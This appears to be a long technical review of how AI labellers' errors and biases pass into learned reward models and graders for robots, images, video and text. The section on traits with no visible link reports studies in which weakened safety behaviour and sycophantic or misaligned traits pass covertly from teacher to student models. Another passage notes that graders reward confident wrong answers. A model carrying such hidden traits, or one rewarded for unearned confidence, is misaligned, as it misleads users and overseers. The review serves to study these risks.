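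RIME's rule may explain why errors on near-equal scores were often so harmful. When the reward model gives each attempt about a 50% chance of being preferred, neither label contradicts its prediction, so a wrong label looks as trustworthy as a right one. Li and colleagues suggest that the method can learn to associate large torques with wrong labels, which may make errors that follow torque easier to catch. On the button task with 40% errors, the agents scored 2,907 when the errors followed the gripper's movement, 1,238 when they were random and 68 when they fell on near-equal scores.

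The researchers also ran three methods with no such filter. On the cheetah task with 40% errors, RIME's agents scored almost zero under the combination of near-equal scores and similar raw movements, while two of the unfiltered methods reached 280 and 240. The third, SURF, did worst overall, possibly because it makes extra labels from the reward model's own predictions and so multiplies the errors. RIME was much better in some conditions. On the quadruped with 10% errors, it beat all three for every error pattern they shared. A developer who doesn't know how the teacher goes wrong can't tell in advance whether a filter built for random errors will help.

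### What a VLM's errors did to the agent

Li and colleagues then replaced the program with real VLMs, using Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to label images from the pole-balancing task (CartPole) and the football task. For each labeller, they also trained an agent on correct labels, after flipping at random the same share that the labeller got wrong. Higher returns are better.

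| Task | VLM size | Labels wrong | Return with VLM labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the error rate is 45.8%. Random flips at that rate should require about 140 times as many labels, and the agent trained on randomly flipped labels failed completely. The agent trained on the VLM's labels did far better with the same share of errors. The researchers found that most of the VLM's mistakes were on similar images, such as two poles leaning in opposite directions at nearly the same angle. Wrong labels on such pairs do little harm because the two images should get nearly the same score.

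Labels that are wrong nearly half the time can still contain a lot of useful information. Suppose nine pairs in ten were near-ties that the teacher labelled by coin toss, and it labelled 92% of the rest correctly. About 46% of its labels would be wrong, but the student would still learn from the remaining tenth that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

The next row shows the opposite result. The 32B model mislabelled only 7% of the CartPole pairs, yet the agent trained on its labels did clearly worse than the one trained on random flips. Perhaps the errors that remain in a better labeller are more systematic, and so more harmful. But Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, and one unlucky run could produce the same result. Only the 7B comparison, which has the larger gap, deserves some weight.

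None of the VLM labellers produced an agent that solved the football task, and the agents trained on labels with random flips also failed. The researchers describe one error on this task in which the two images were clearly different. The ball was already in the goal in one image, but the VLM reported it as out of view and preferred the other. If the VLM does this regularly, it penalises success, and more of its labels would not correct the reward model.

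### Hard pairs in text

Language models that label text also make more mistakes on close calls. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of summaries for which people had recorded both a preference and their confidence in it, from 1 to 9. When LLaMA-3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, labelled the pairs, it matched the human preferences less often where people were less confident. The same was true of a reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained on AI labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reward model's drop in accuracy came from bad labels, since a small model would find these pairs hard even if it were trained on perfect labels.

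The formula for random errors shows roughly how such labels affect the scores. For an easy pair with p = 0.95 and an error rate of 5%, the labels favour the better example 90.5% of the time, and the pair keeps 77% of its true score gap (2.25 out of 2.94). For a hard pair with p = 0.6 and an error rate of 40%, the labels favour the better example 52% of the time, and the pair keeps 20% of its gap (0.08 out of 0.41). The student therefore separates good examples from bad ones well enough but can barely tell good ones from slightly better ones.

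Labelling errors do less harm when the teacher guesses on pairs it can't decide. If it instead falls back on a surface feature such as length, it can mislabel more than half of the hard pairs in which the worse answer is longer, and the student then learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs. This happens on hard pairs because a small bonus for length can decide a close call, though it would make no difference between a good answer and a terrible one.

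### Are human labels unbiased?

People sometimes describe human labels as noisy but right on average, and AI labels as consistent but biased. If that were true, more human labels would always help, while more AI labels would eventually stop helping.

Standard training treats each human judgement as "noisy but unbiased", an assumption that Ferrara and colleagues argue rarely holds. They trained language models on MultiPref, a collection of 30,847 judgements from 227 human annotators, and the models learned the annotators' preference for longer answers and Markdown formatting. Correcting for a length bias shared by the annotators removed about half of the lengthening without lowering the judged quality of the answers. This suggests that much of the added length had not improved them.

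*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes length as systematically confounding human preference judgements. It cites an estimate that a language model that simply preferred longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a large public voting site, and 57.7% in another dataset. Longer answers can also be better, so not all of this preference is bias. But even a slight preference for length matters, because training can amplify it.

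AI labels aren't reliably consistent either, as Ovis2's order bias and Gemini's changing grades for the same images show.

How much individual quirks affect the labels depends more on the number of annotators than on whether they are human or AI. When many annotators label a dataset, a quirk that only one of them has affects few labels, and opposite quirks partly cancel, but the bias they share remains. A single AI teacher applies all of its quirks to every label, including those that another model wouldn't share, and a single human annotator who labelled everything would have the same problem. Several AI teachers would help only as far as their biases differ, and models that learned from similar data may well share many of them.

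### Losses that resist wrong labels

Some developers try to limit the damage from wrong labels by changing how the reward model learns. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each label shifts the gap between the two responses' scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that label, so the labels that most contradict the model have the largest effect. If the model gives response A a 95% chance of being preferred, a label favouring B has a weight of 0.95 and a label favouring A has a weight of 0.05, so a wrong label on a clear case like this has as much effect as 19 correct ones.

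The mean absolute error is 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the labelled answer, and its gradient on the scores has size P(1 − P). In the same example, this is 0.0475 for either label, so a wrong label affects the scores no more than a right one, and the model follows the majority. If 74% of the labels favour A, the average loss is 0.74(1 − P) + 0.26P, where P is now the probability of A. This loss is lowest at P = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at P = 0.74. The mean absolute error therefore reverses the shrinking that random errors cause, but it overcorrects because it also treats real disagreement among judges as error.

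By the same calculation, the mean absolute error can't remove a systematic error. In the example with the bonus, only 38% of the labels favour the better attempt, so the average loss is lowest at P = 0. The mean absolute error therefore pushes the student towards certainty that the worse attempt is better, whereas cross-entropy leaves it moderately wrong.

Experiments with VLM labels have given mixed results. Müller and Kudenko found that cross-entropy and mean absolute error performed about equally well on four robot-arm tasks. That fits their set-up, since cross-entropy already preserves the order under random errors and their shaping reward needs only that order. But Luu and colleagues, who trained on VLM ratings, found that switching to mean absolute error helped more than any of their other changes. Their ratings had several grades, which is a different problem from choosing between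 two images, and each of their results comes from three runs.

Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which makes each label slightly less certain, here by spreading 10% of its weight evenly over three grades. It didn't help on the drawer task. They suggest the method needs a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, which is hard to get for a VLM. Overall, changing the loss looks worth trying on ratings but unlikely to help much with pairwise choices.

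### Content biases in the student

Biases in a teacher's labels matter more if students learn them, and reward models in use do have such biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five trained reward models for text in *One Bias After Another*, including one that led a public ranking.

One test for length bias used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length and a correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when both answers were of normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen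 training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. An agent trained against such a grader would be rewarded for sounding confident whether or not it was right.

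Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models' scores depended on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. Earlier work they cite found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. If one developer's models serve as teacher, student and agent, all three could share a preference that a human judge doesn't.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and language models used as judges with those of people. The models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

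None of these measurements traces a bias from a particular teacher to its student. Some of the bias could come from human labels, or from the language model that the developer turned into a grader. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training procedure and differ in their base model, so comparing them can help separate those causes. The planted signatures are better evidence of cause, because the researchers knew what bias they had put into the labels. But in that experiment they used the labels to train a model that writes text rather than a reward model, and they simulated the annotators.

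All of these examples also come from language. Robot graders might overrate smooth movements, tidy backgrounds or a gripper near the handle, as language graders can overrate long answers. Similar tests on trained robot graders would be needed to show whether they do.

### Traits with no visible link to the labels

A bonus for length is visible in the examples, so a developer who thinks of it can check for it. But research on subliminal learning has found that a model can pick up a trait from another model, its teacher, through data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The trait usually passes through text the teacher wrote. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that a share of up to 0.61 of a teacher's weakened safety behaviour reached students of the same model family through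 harmless text.

Preference labels contain much less information than text, but they can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral language model write number sequences. A second copy of the model, prompted to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers marked as "preferred" the sequence whose probability rose most when the judge had the animal prompt. Training the neutral model on those labels made it fonder of the animal, and training it on the reversed labels made it less fond. The effect varied across the three animals tested and was weakest for pandas.

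That experiment isolated the trait by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which no ordinary developer would do. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward. They tested 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the text didn't meet their rules. The trait passed to the student in 17 combinations, at a 5% false discovery rate. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

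Kim and Choi detected no transfer of traits from judge to student when the two came from different model families, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a case where traits did transfer. A small model prompted to be sycophantic or misaligned scored 740,000 existing preference pairs by how well they fitted the prompt, and training on the 25,000 best-fitting pairs passed the trait to unrelated models. Using a model to choose which pairs to keep may therefore be riskier than using it to label all of them.

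More data can strengthen a hidden trait, much as it strengthens a visible bias. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained student models on text from teacher models that had each been given a favourite animal. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out from the alternatives for 2 of the 16 teachers, and with 40,000 it did so for 14. Repeating a few examples many times passed on the trait less effectively than using more distinct ones. A small trial run could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

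In all of these experiments, the student writes text. They didn't test whether a hidden preference can also pass to a grader, which returns a score. The risk is probably greatest for a grader built from the same language model as its teacher. It is probably much lower for a small image network trained from random weights, as some robot graders are, because it has little in common with the VLM that labelled its data.

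## When a student can judge better than its teacher

A student that learns from flawed labels doesn't have to repeat every flaw. It will disagree with its teacher on some cases, and if it is right in most of those cases, it is more accurate than the teacher.

### How the disagreements combine

Take verdicts with two possible answers, such as safe and unsafe. Let a be the share of cases on which the teacher disagrees with human judges, b the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and c the share on which both happen at once. With only two answers, a student that departs from a wrong teacher must land on the human answer. The student therefore disagrees with humans on a share of cases equal to

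a + b − 2c

In the first section's example, the teacher disagreed with humans on 20% of cases (a) and the student disagreed with the teacher on 10% (b), so the student could disagree with humans on anywhere from 10% to 30%. If the student's departures from the teacher were unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the two would overlap on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases (c), and the student would disagree with humans on 26%. The student beats the teacher only if more than half of its departures fall on cases the teacher got wrong, which make up only a fifth of the total.

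If the judges can also answer "tie", the range is the same, but it is harder for a student to improve on its teacher because it can reject the teacher's wrong answer and still choose the other wrong one.

Random labelling errors, unlike systematic ones, average out with enough data, so a student can judge better than a teacher that makes them. If the teacher makes only random errors, the student's disagreements with it can all be corrections.

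A small student may also miss distinctions that its teacher makes and rely on an easier cue, such as style. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-4o's choices between pairs of answers. They tested both models on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones. GPT-4o chose correctly on 83.8% of the easy pairs and 48.2% of the hard ones. The student scored 91.9% and 13.6%, so it followed style far more than its teacher did.

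Some of that preference may have come from the student's base model. Before training on GPT-4o's labels, the Qwen model scored 69.6% on easy pairs and 34.3% on hard ones when prompted to judge them directly. The researchers also attribute the preference to the training pairs. Different models had written the two answers, so the better answer often differed in length and formatting as well as quality, and a student could predict most labels correctly from style.

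To fix this, they had GPT-4o repair the rejected answer with as few changes as possible, so that the two answers in a pair differed in quality but hardly at all in style. They also trained the student to match the gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two answers, and to keep predicting GPT-4o's own text so that it kept its language ability. The student's score on hard pairs rose to 32.2%, still well below the teacher's. On IFBench, which tests whether a grader detects that an answer breaks specific instructions, the improved student scored 57.9% and GPT-4o scored 50.8%. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had supplied repaired answers as well as verdicts, and it had to identify what was wrong with an answer before it could repair it.

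Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report all three comparisons for a system that judges search results at LinkedIn. The teacher, OpenAI's o3, follows a written policy to grade each result's relevance from 0 to 4. The student, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned from 312,000 of these grades. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of kappa, which counts close grades as partial agreement. In searches for people, the kappa was 0.77 between teacher and human experts, 0.81 between student and teacher, and 0.73 between student and experts. The kappa between two experts was 0.83.

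The formula gives a rough estimate of what share of the student's departures from the teacher were corrections. If these were evenly balanced two-way verdicts on the same cases, the kappas would mean that the teacher disagreed with the experts on 11.5% of cases, the student with the teacher on 9.5%, and the student with the experts on 13.5%. Then c would be 3.75%, so about 40% of the student's departures would be corrections. If the student departed from the teacher at random, 11.5% of its departures would be corrections. It would need more than 50% to agree with the experts more often than the teacher does.

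The student's agreement with the experts depended a good deal on its training. An early version reached a kappa of only 0.54. The team improved the student by adding examples of the rarer low grades, updating all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, and improving the teacher.

LinkedIn still found it worthwhile to use a student slightly worse than its teacher, because the teacher costs 92 times as much per judgement as the student, and human judges cost at least 154 times as much, even at the lowest crowdworking rates. The company then trained an even smaller model on the student's grades to rank live search results. That model has a kappa of 0.77 with the student, but this doesn't measure its agreement with people, and it is now three steps removed from human judgement.

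### Correcting the labels before training

If copying alone rarely beats the teacher, a developer can try to improve the labels before training the student. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in stages in *WorldReward* and measured the student's agreement with people after each stage.

Their student grades videos from world models, which generate what a camera would see as a user steers it through a scene. It compares two videos made from the same starting image and commands, and decides which follows the commands better and which looks better. A wrong turn may last only a few frames, so the student judges four steps at a time. A vote across these chunks decides the result for the whole video.

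Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a reasoned comparison and verdicts for about 100,000 chunks. GPT-5.5 then audited these annotations, opening more detailed images where it was unsure, and revised 42.1% of them. Of these revisions, 67.4% changed only the written reasoning, so the audit changed a verdict in about 14% of all annotations. Human reviewers confirmed 87.0% of the revisions they checked.

The researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the annotations from each stage. For the test, three people judged each of 760 new video pairs on appearance, motion and how well the videos followed the commands, and could answer A, B or tie. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each grader matched the human verdict.

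| Grader | Commands | Appearance | Motion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging directly | 65.8 | 80.1 | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| Student trained on Gemini's annotations | 66.8 | 78.9 | 60.3 | 68.7 |
| Student after GPT-5.5's audit | 75.8 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Student after audit and human review | 77.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.5, judging directly | 74.2 | 79.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 |

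The plain student did no better than Gemini. Either Gemini made few random errors that averaging over 100,000 examples could remove, or the student gained only as much from averaging as it lost by copying Gemini imperfectly.

After the audit, the student was clearly better than Gemini, the model that first labelled its data. But the audit also brought in GPT-5.5, which was 5.6 points better than Gemini when it judged the videos itself. The audit improved the student by 7.3 points, and the first 5.8 only brought it up to GPT-5.5's level. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from adding a stronger teacher rather than from the auditing procedure. Training a student only on GPT-5.5's own annotations would help separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include this test.

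The written reasoning also made a large difference. Trained on the final verdicts alone, the student averaged 72.5%, below GPT-5.5. Adding a short overall comparison of the two videos raised this to 74.9%, and adding a separate analysis of each video raised it to 77.3%. This may be why an audit that mostly rewrote reasoning helped so much.

With 760 pairs, each accuracy in the table has a margin of error of about three points. The final student beat GPT-5.5 by 26 pairs on commands, 11 on appearance and 27 on motion. If only one of the two graders was right on a fifth of the pairs, a lead would have to be about 24 pairs to stand out from chance, so the leads on commands and motion only just qualify. The 1.4-point gain from human review could also be due to chance, but the gain from the audit is too large for that. The student's agreement also fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points when the researchers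 randomised which video came first.

The researchers then used the student's verdicts as the reward for training a world model. In a blinded study, three people judged each of 200 video pairs, comparing the new model's videos with those of other models. One of those models was trained on an older combination of rewards, which checked the camera's path and scored single frames. People favoured the new model on following commands in 39.8% of judgements and the model trained on the older rewards in 34.8%, and called the rest ties. That five-point lead is smaller than its margin of error, which is at least seven points. The new model had a clear lead on visual quality, at 48.9% against 25.2%.

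In the same study, the student matched individual human judgements 70.3% of the time on commands and 72.9% on visual quality, while GPT-5.5 matched 69.1% and 72.0%. Each figure has a margin of more than three points, so the differences are too small to show which grader is better. There is strong evidence that the student beat Gemini, but only weak evidence that it beat GPT-5.5.

### Editing labels that contradict each other

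A developer without a stronger teacher can still check the teacher's labels for contradictions. The *TrustRoboReward* method, described earlier, keeps the teacher's comparisons and changes any 1–5 scores that conflict with them.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons rank the attempts correctly, the edited scores, before rounding, are at least as close to the true scores as the originals were, measured by total squared error. Suppose the teacher scored two attempts 3 and 2, but its comparison favoured the second. Editing gives both attempts 2.5. If the comparison was right and the true scores are 2 and 3, the squared error falls from 2 to 0.5. If the comparison was wrong and the original scores were right, the error rises from 0 to 0.5. The researchers also warn that biased comparisons will bias the scores.

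On 7,030 examples with human labels, a 4-billion-parameter student got a combined result of 77.96 for scores and comparisons. Its teacher, GPT-5-mini, got 78.09, which is practically the same. A student trained on the unedited labels got 77.09.

Even that small gain may not be due to the editing. The edited scores were used only in an extra round of reinforcement learning, which the student trained on unedited labels didn't have. Without that round, the student trained on the remaining labels scored 76.59, slightly below the student trained on all the labels, unedited.

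The method had a larger effect on consistency. The new student's scores agreed with its own comparisons 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the teacher and 64.8% for the student trained on unedited labels. Greater consistency is useful for training because contradictory rewards push an agent towards conflicting behaviour. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the student was no more accurate than its teacher.

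### Copying a teacher or learning from people directly

Sometimes a developer has enough human labels to train the student without a teacher. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried training a student with and without a teacher to grade computer-generated images. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well it matched the prompt. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter teacher on these scores. The teacher writes out its reasoning, then gives a probability for each possible score.

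A 9-billion-parameter student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each score, which carry more information than a single score, without writing any reasoning. Suppose the teacher gives one image a 20% chance of deserving 3.5, a 50% chance of 4 and a 30% chance of 4.5, and gives another image 30%, 50% and 20% for the same scores. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.05 and 3.95. A student trained on the probabilities can learn that the first image is slightly better, while one trained on the most likely score would be taught to rate them equally.

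On pairs of images from a held-out test set, the teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. The best 9-billion-parameter model trained directly on the human scores reached 84.0%, and the simplest version reached 74.6%. A model of this size therefore matched human preferences better when it learned from the teacher than when it learned directly from people. The student also answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a model of its size that reasons as the teacher does generates about 750 tokens.

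Both teacher and student made most of their mistakes on pairs that people had scored similarly. On pairs where the human scores differed by more than half a point, the teacher was right 98.9% of the time and the student 98.0%. The researchers also trained an image generator using the student as the reward model, then showed annotators its images next to the original generator's without saying which was which. Across 400 prompts, the trained generator's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 41.3 percentage points.

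These results come from the company's own test set, and the teacher still has a small lead. But they suggest that a developer with a fixed set of human scores may do better by training a large teacher on those scores and then copying it.

That advice depends on how good the teacher is where the student has to copy it. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, prove that imitating a biased teacher can leave a permanent gap, even if the teacher is better than any possible student. Their example is a judge that answers yes or no to eight questions, in two groups of four:

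| | Right answers | Teacher's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes, yes, no, yes | 73%, 73%, 27%, 56% |
| Group 2 | yes, yes, no, no | 73%, 73%, 27%, 53% |

The teacher favours the right answer on seven questions and slightly favours the wrong one on the last. The student is too simple to distinguish questions within a group, so it gives every question in a group the same probability of "yes". Training also penalises the student for moving too far from an untrained model that guesses, which keeps all its probabilities moderate.

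A student with access to the right answers does best by choosing 62% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. A student that imitates the teacher as closely as possible chooses 58% and 57%, because it averages the teacher's leanings, including the weak ones on the last question of each group. On average, the teacher gives the right answer 67.7% of the time, the best student 53.1% and the imitating student 51.9%. The gap between the two students is only about one point, but more data from the teacher cannot close it.

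The proposed fix is to correct the teacher using trusted feedback on other questions and have the student learn from the corrected version. Hu and colleagues prove that if the correction carries over to the questions the student has to answer, the student approaches the best one possible. They have not yet tried the method on real language models.

The theorem fits the results of *Z-Reward*, where the human scores corrected the teacher before the student copied it, and of *WorldReward*, where copying Gemini's uncorrected annotations gained nothing. In both cases the useful information came from outside the original teacher, and the student made it possible to apply that information with little compute.

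### Choosing what people should label

People can't check every label, so developers try to send them the ones most likely to be wrong. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model (VLM) labels pairs of attempts, and a reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the system computes the loss from the first section, −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the VLM's label. Like RIME, the filter from the previous section, it accepts the label if the loss is low and reverses it if the loss is very high. People label a random sample of the pairs in between, as many as the budget allows.

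With thresholds of 1 and 4, for example, the software would accept a label when P is above 37% and reverse it when P is below 2%. The lower threshold changes during training because the reward model's early predictions are less reliable. The human labels also help retrain two small layers on top of the VLM, so its later labels should improve. Ghosh and colleagues report that agents did as well as or better than they did under earlier methods, with as little as half the human labelling.

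Choosing relevant cases can matter more than collecting a great many. Zhou and colleagues compared their student with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model whose developers combined human and AI work to curate preference data on a very large scale. On a test of Arabic answers, the student trained on 10,000 Arabic examples scored 85.4%, while the Skywork model, with 40 million examples, scored 81.3%. (The student had an advantage, since its training examples came from the same collection as the test. GPT-5 also filtered the test examples, so the result isn't a pure measure of human agreement.)

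Selecting uncertain cases works poorly when the teacher is confidently wrong. Suppose the VLM nearly always labels as better the attempt in which the gripper stays close to the handle, even if the drawer stays shut. The reward model learns this from the labels and soon gives the wrong attempt a 99% chance of being better. The loss on a wrong label is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the software accepts the label and nobody looks at the pair. If the VLM labels one of these pairs correctly, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which is high enough under the thresholds above that the software reverses the correct label.

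The reward model can't independently check the VLM here because it learned from the VLM. The VLM's stated confidence wouldn't be a reliable check either, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer.

*WorldReward* had a similar gap. Human reviewers checked only the annotations that GPT-5.5 had revised. The other 57.9% went into training without that check, and an unknown number of them may contain mistakes that Gemini and GPT-5.5 both made.

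Reviewing only disagreements can also make a teacher look better than it is. Le and colleagues raised agreement between their teacher and human experts from a kappa of 0.67 to 0.77. The first 0.04 of that increase came from correcting human labels after the teacher had disagreed with them. Experts confirmed that these labels were wrong, often because a person had overlooked something in a long document, so the corrections were probably justified. But this kind of review can only raise agreement, because it misses the cases where the teacher and the person made the same mistake.

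The simplest safeguard is for human reviewers to spend part of their time checking a random sample of the labels that the software would otherwise accept. If a particular error affects 2% of these labels, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95). Recognising a pattern takes several examples, so a developer would need more checks than that. Reviewers should also judge each pair before they see the teacher's answer, since a confident explanation could persuade them to accept a mistake.

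Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare errors. A developer who suspects a particular bias can look for it directly, such as by asking people to judge pairs where the worse attempt has the gripper near the handle. This takes far fewer labels, but it only finds biases somebody has thought of.

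## Testing a learned grader against human judgement

Random checks of a teacher model's labels can reveal patterns of error, but they don't measure how often the finished grader agrees with people. Measuring that requires a separate set of examples judged by people. In some published tests, a model proposed the labels or helped to approve them, so the accuracy figures partly measure how well a grader imitates that model.

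### What a valid test needs

If the AI that labelled the training data also labels the test set, the test measures only how well the reward model reproduces that AI's labels, and adding more examples doesn't change this. For example, in a robot drawer task, the AI might favour attempts where the gripper is near the handle. A reward model that correctly judges only the drawer would then lose points for disagreeing with the AI.

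Human labels provide an independent test of a learned grader only if the judges don't see the verdicts of the grader, the teacher (the AI that labelled its training data) or one another. Seeing a proposed answer can sway a judge, an effect called anchoring.

Several people should judge each example, so that one person's mistakes don't count as the grader's errors. Having several judges also shows how often people agree with each other, and the grader's score is hard to interpret without that figure. Both agreement rates must be measured the same way. In the first section's example, each annotator gave the right answer 85% of the time, and two annotators agreed on about 75% of pairs. By the same arithmetic, a majority vote of three such annotators is right about 94% of the time, and a grader exactly as good as one annotator would match that vote on 81% of pairs. Comparing that 81% with the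 75% would make the grader look better than a person when it is only equal to one. Comparing the grader with each judge separately avoids this problem.

The test should also include behaviour from systems that supplied none of the training examples. Clips from one robot, camera and room look alike, and a grader can do well on them by using cues that are absent elsewhere. (The mix of examples matters too, since test sets often contain far more failures than real use does.)

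### How RoboReward made its labels

The *RoboReward* project, published in January 2026, trained graders for robot videos and built a public test for them. Public collections of robot videos mostly contain successes, but a grader also has to learn to recognize failure, so the researchers turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure.

One method kept the video and rewrote the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot earns the top score of 5 for that task. If the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video earns partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. If the instruction was to clean the pot, it earns a 1. GPT-5 mini described each video using one frame per second and planned instructions that would earn scores of 1 to 4. A small text model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked the result. The other method kept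 the instruction and cut the video short at fixed points, and GPT-5 mini checked those scores too.

One source, RoboArena, already contained real failures. Its human operators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the project converted these scores to the 1–5 scale.

The training set had 45,072 examples, including 7,337 from RoboArena. The researchers used it to train two students from Qwen3-VL models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The test set had 2,831 examples from 23 sources. No task description appears in both sets, but all 23 sources also supplied training examples. The test therefore covers new instructions on familiar robots but doesn't show how the students would do on an unfamiliar one.

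### What the reviewers approved

One person reviewed each test example. The reviewer saw the video, the instruction, the proposed score, the scoring scale and GPT-5 mini's written reasons for its verdict on that score, then accepted or rejected the score. The researchers dropped the rejected examples.

Both features can raise measured agreement. Suppose a teacher proposes "pass" or "fail" for 100 clips, and people judging independently would agree with 80 of its verdicts. A student agrees with the people on 72 of those 80 clips and 4 of the other 20, or 76 in total. The table compares the student's score on three versions of the test with that of a grader that always agrees with people.

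| Test set | Clips | Student | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human labels | 100 | 76% | 100% |
| Reviewers reject all 20 wrong labels | 80 | 90% | 100% |
| Reviewers reject 10 wrong labels and accept 10 | 90 | 89% | 89% |

In the second row, the student gains 14 points because the test no longer includes the clips that the teacher misjudged, most of which the student misjudged too. In the third, the teacher's reasoning persuades the reviewers half the time. The student gets credit for repeating the teacher's mistake on eight of the ten wrong labels, while the perfect grader is marked wrong on all ten, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

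The project's results suggest that approving a score is a much weaker check than producing one. GPT-5 mini had approved the scores of the rewritten and shortened examples, but when it scored videos from scratch, it was off by an average of 0.68 points across the sources that contain those examples. The human reviewers may have been more careful, but the paper doesn't report how many examples they rejected. It also doesn't report how much two people's scores would differ, so it is hard to say whether an error of 0.68 is large.

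RoboArena is a partial check because people proposed its scores, though the reviewers filtered its examples too. It supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples but counts for only about 4% of the overall figure, which weights all 23 sources equally. The table gives the average distance from the label in points, so lower is better.

| Grader | All 23 sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
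| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Student, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| The same student, trained without the artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Overall, GPT-5 mini beats the untrained Qwen model by 0.2 points. On RoboArena, where GPT-5 mini didn't plan the labels, the two score about the same. Helping to make the test probably inflated GPT-5 mini's score, but that can't fully explain its high rank, since it beats GPT-5 on both measures.

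In the last two rows, adding the artificial failures to the students' training data cut the overall error from 1.450 to 0.845 but left the error on RoboArena unchanged. The researchers conclude that the artificial failures help the grader generalise to other robots. This is plausible, since a student that has seen only successes from a robot will tend to give that robot a 5 whatever it does. But RoboArena uses a single type of robot, and for all the others the evidence is agreement with labels made by the same process as the training labels. The 8-billion-parameter student's error on RoboArena was 0.768, compared with 0.847 for its untrained version, which is better evidence that training brought it closer to human scores.

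### Whether accuracy predicts what an agent learns

A developer who uses a grader as a reward cares more about how well the resulting agent performs than about the grader's error. *RoboReward* compared the two on three simulated robot-arm tasks. It used an untrained grader and others from several stages of training, measured each one's error on held-out attempts, and trained an agent with each. The correlation between the graders' accuracy and the agents' success was 0.83.

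In that experiment, the correct scores came from the simulator, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with human judgement. The graders also ranged from untrained to fully trained. A strong correlation over so wide a range doesn't mean that a small difference between two good graders will affect the agent.

The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The robot started from the same policy each time and got its reward from a person, the 8-billion-parameter student or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general VLM that Google built for robotics. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

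| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Student | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

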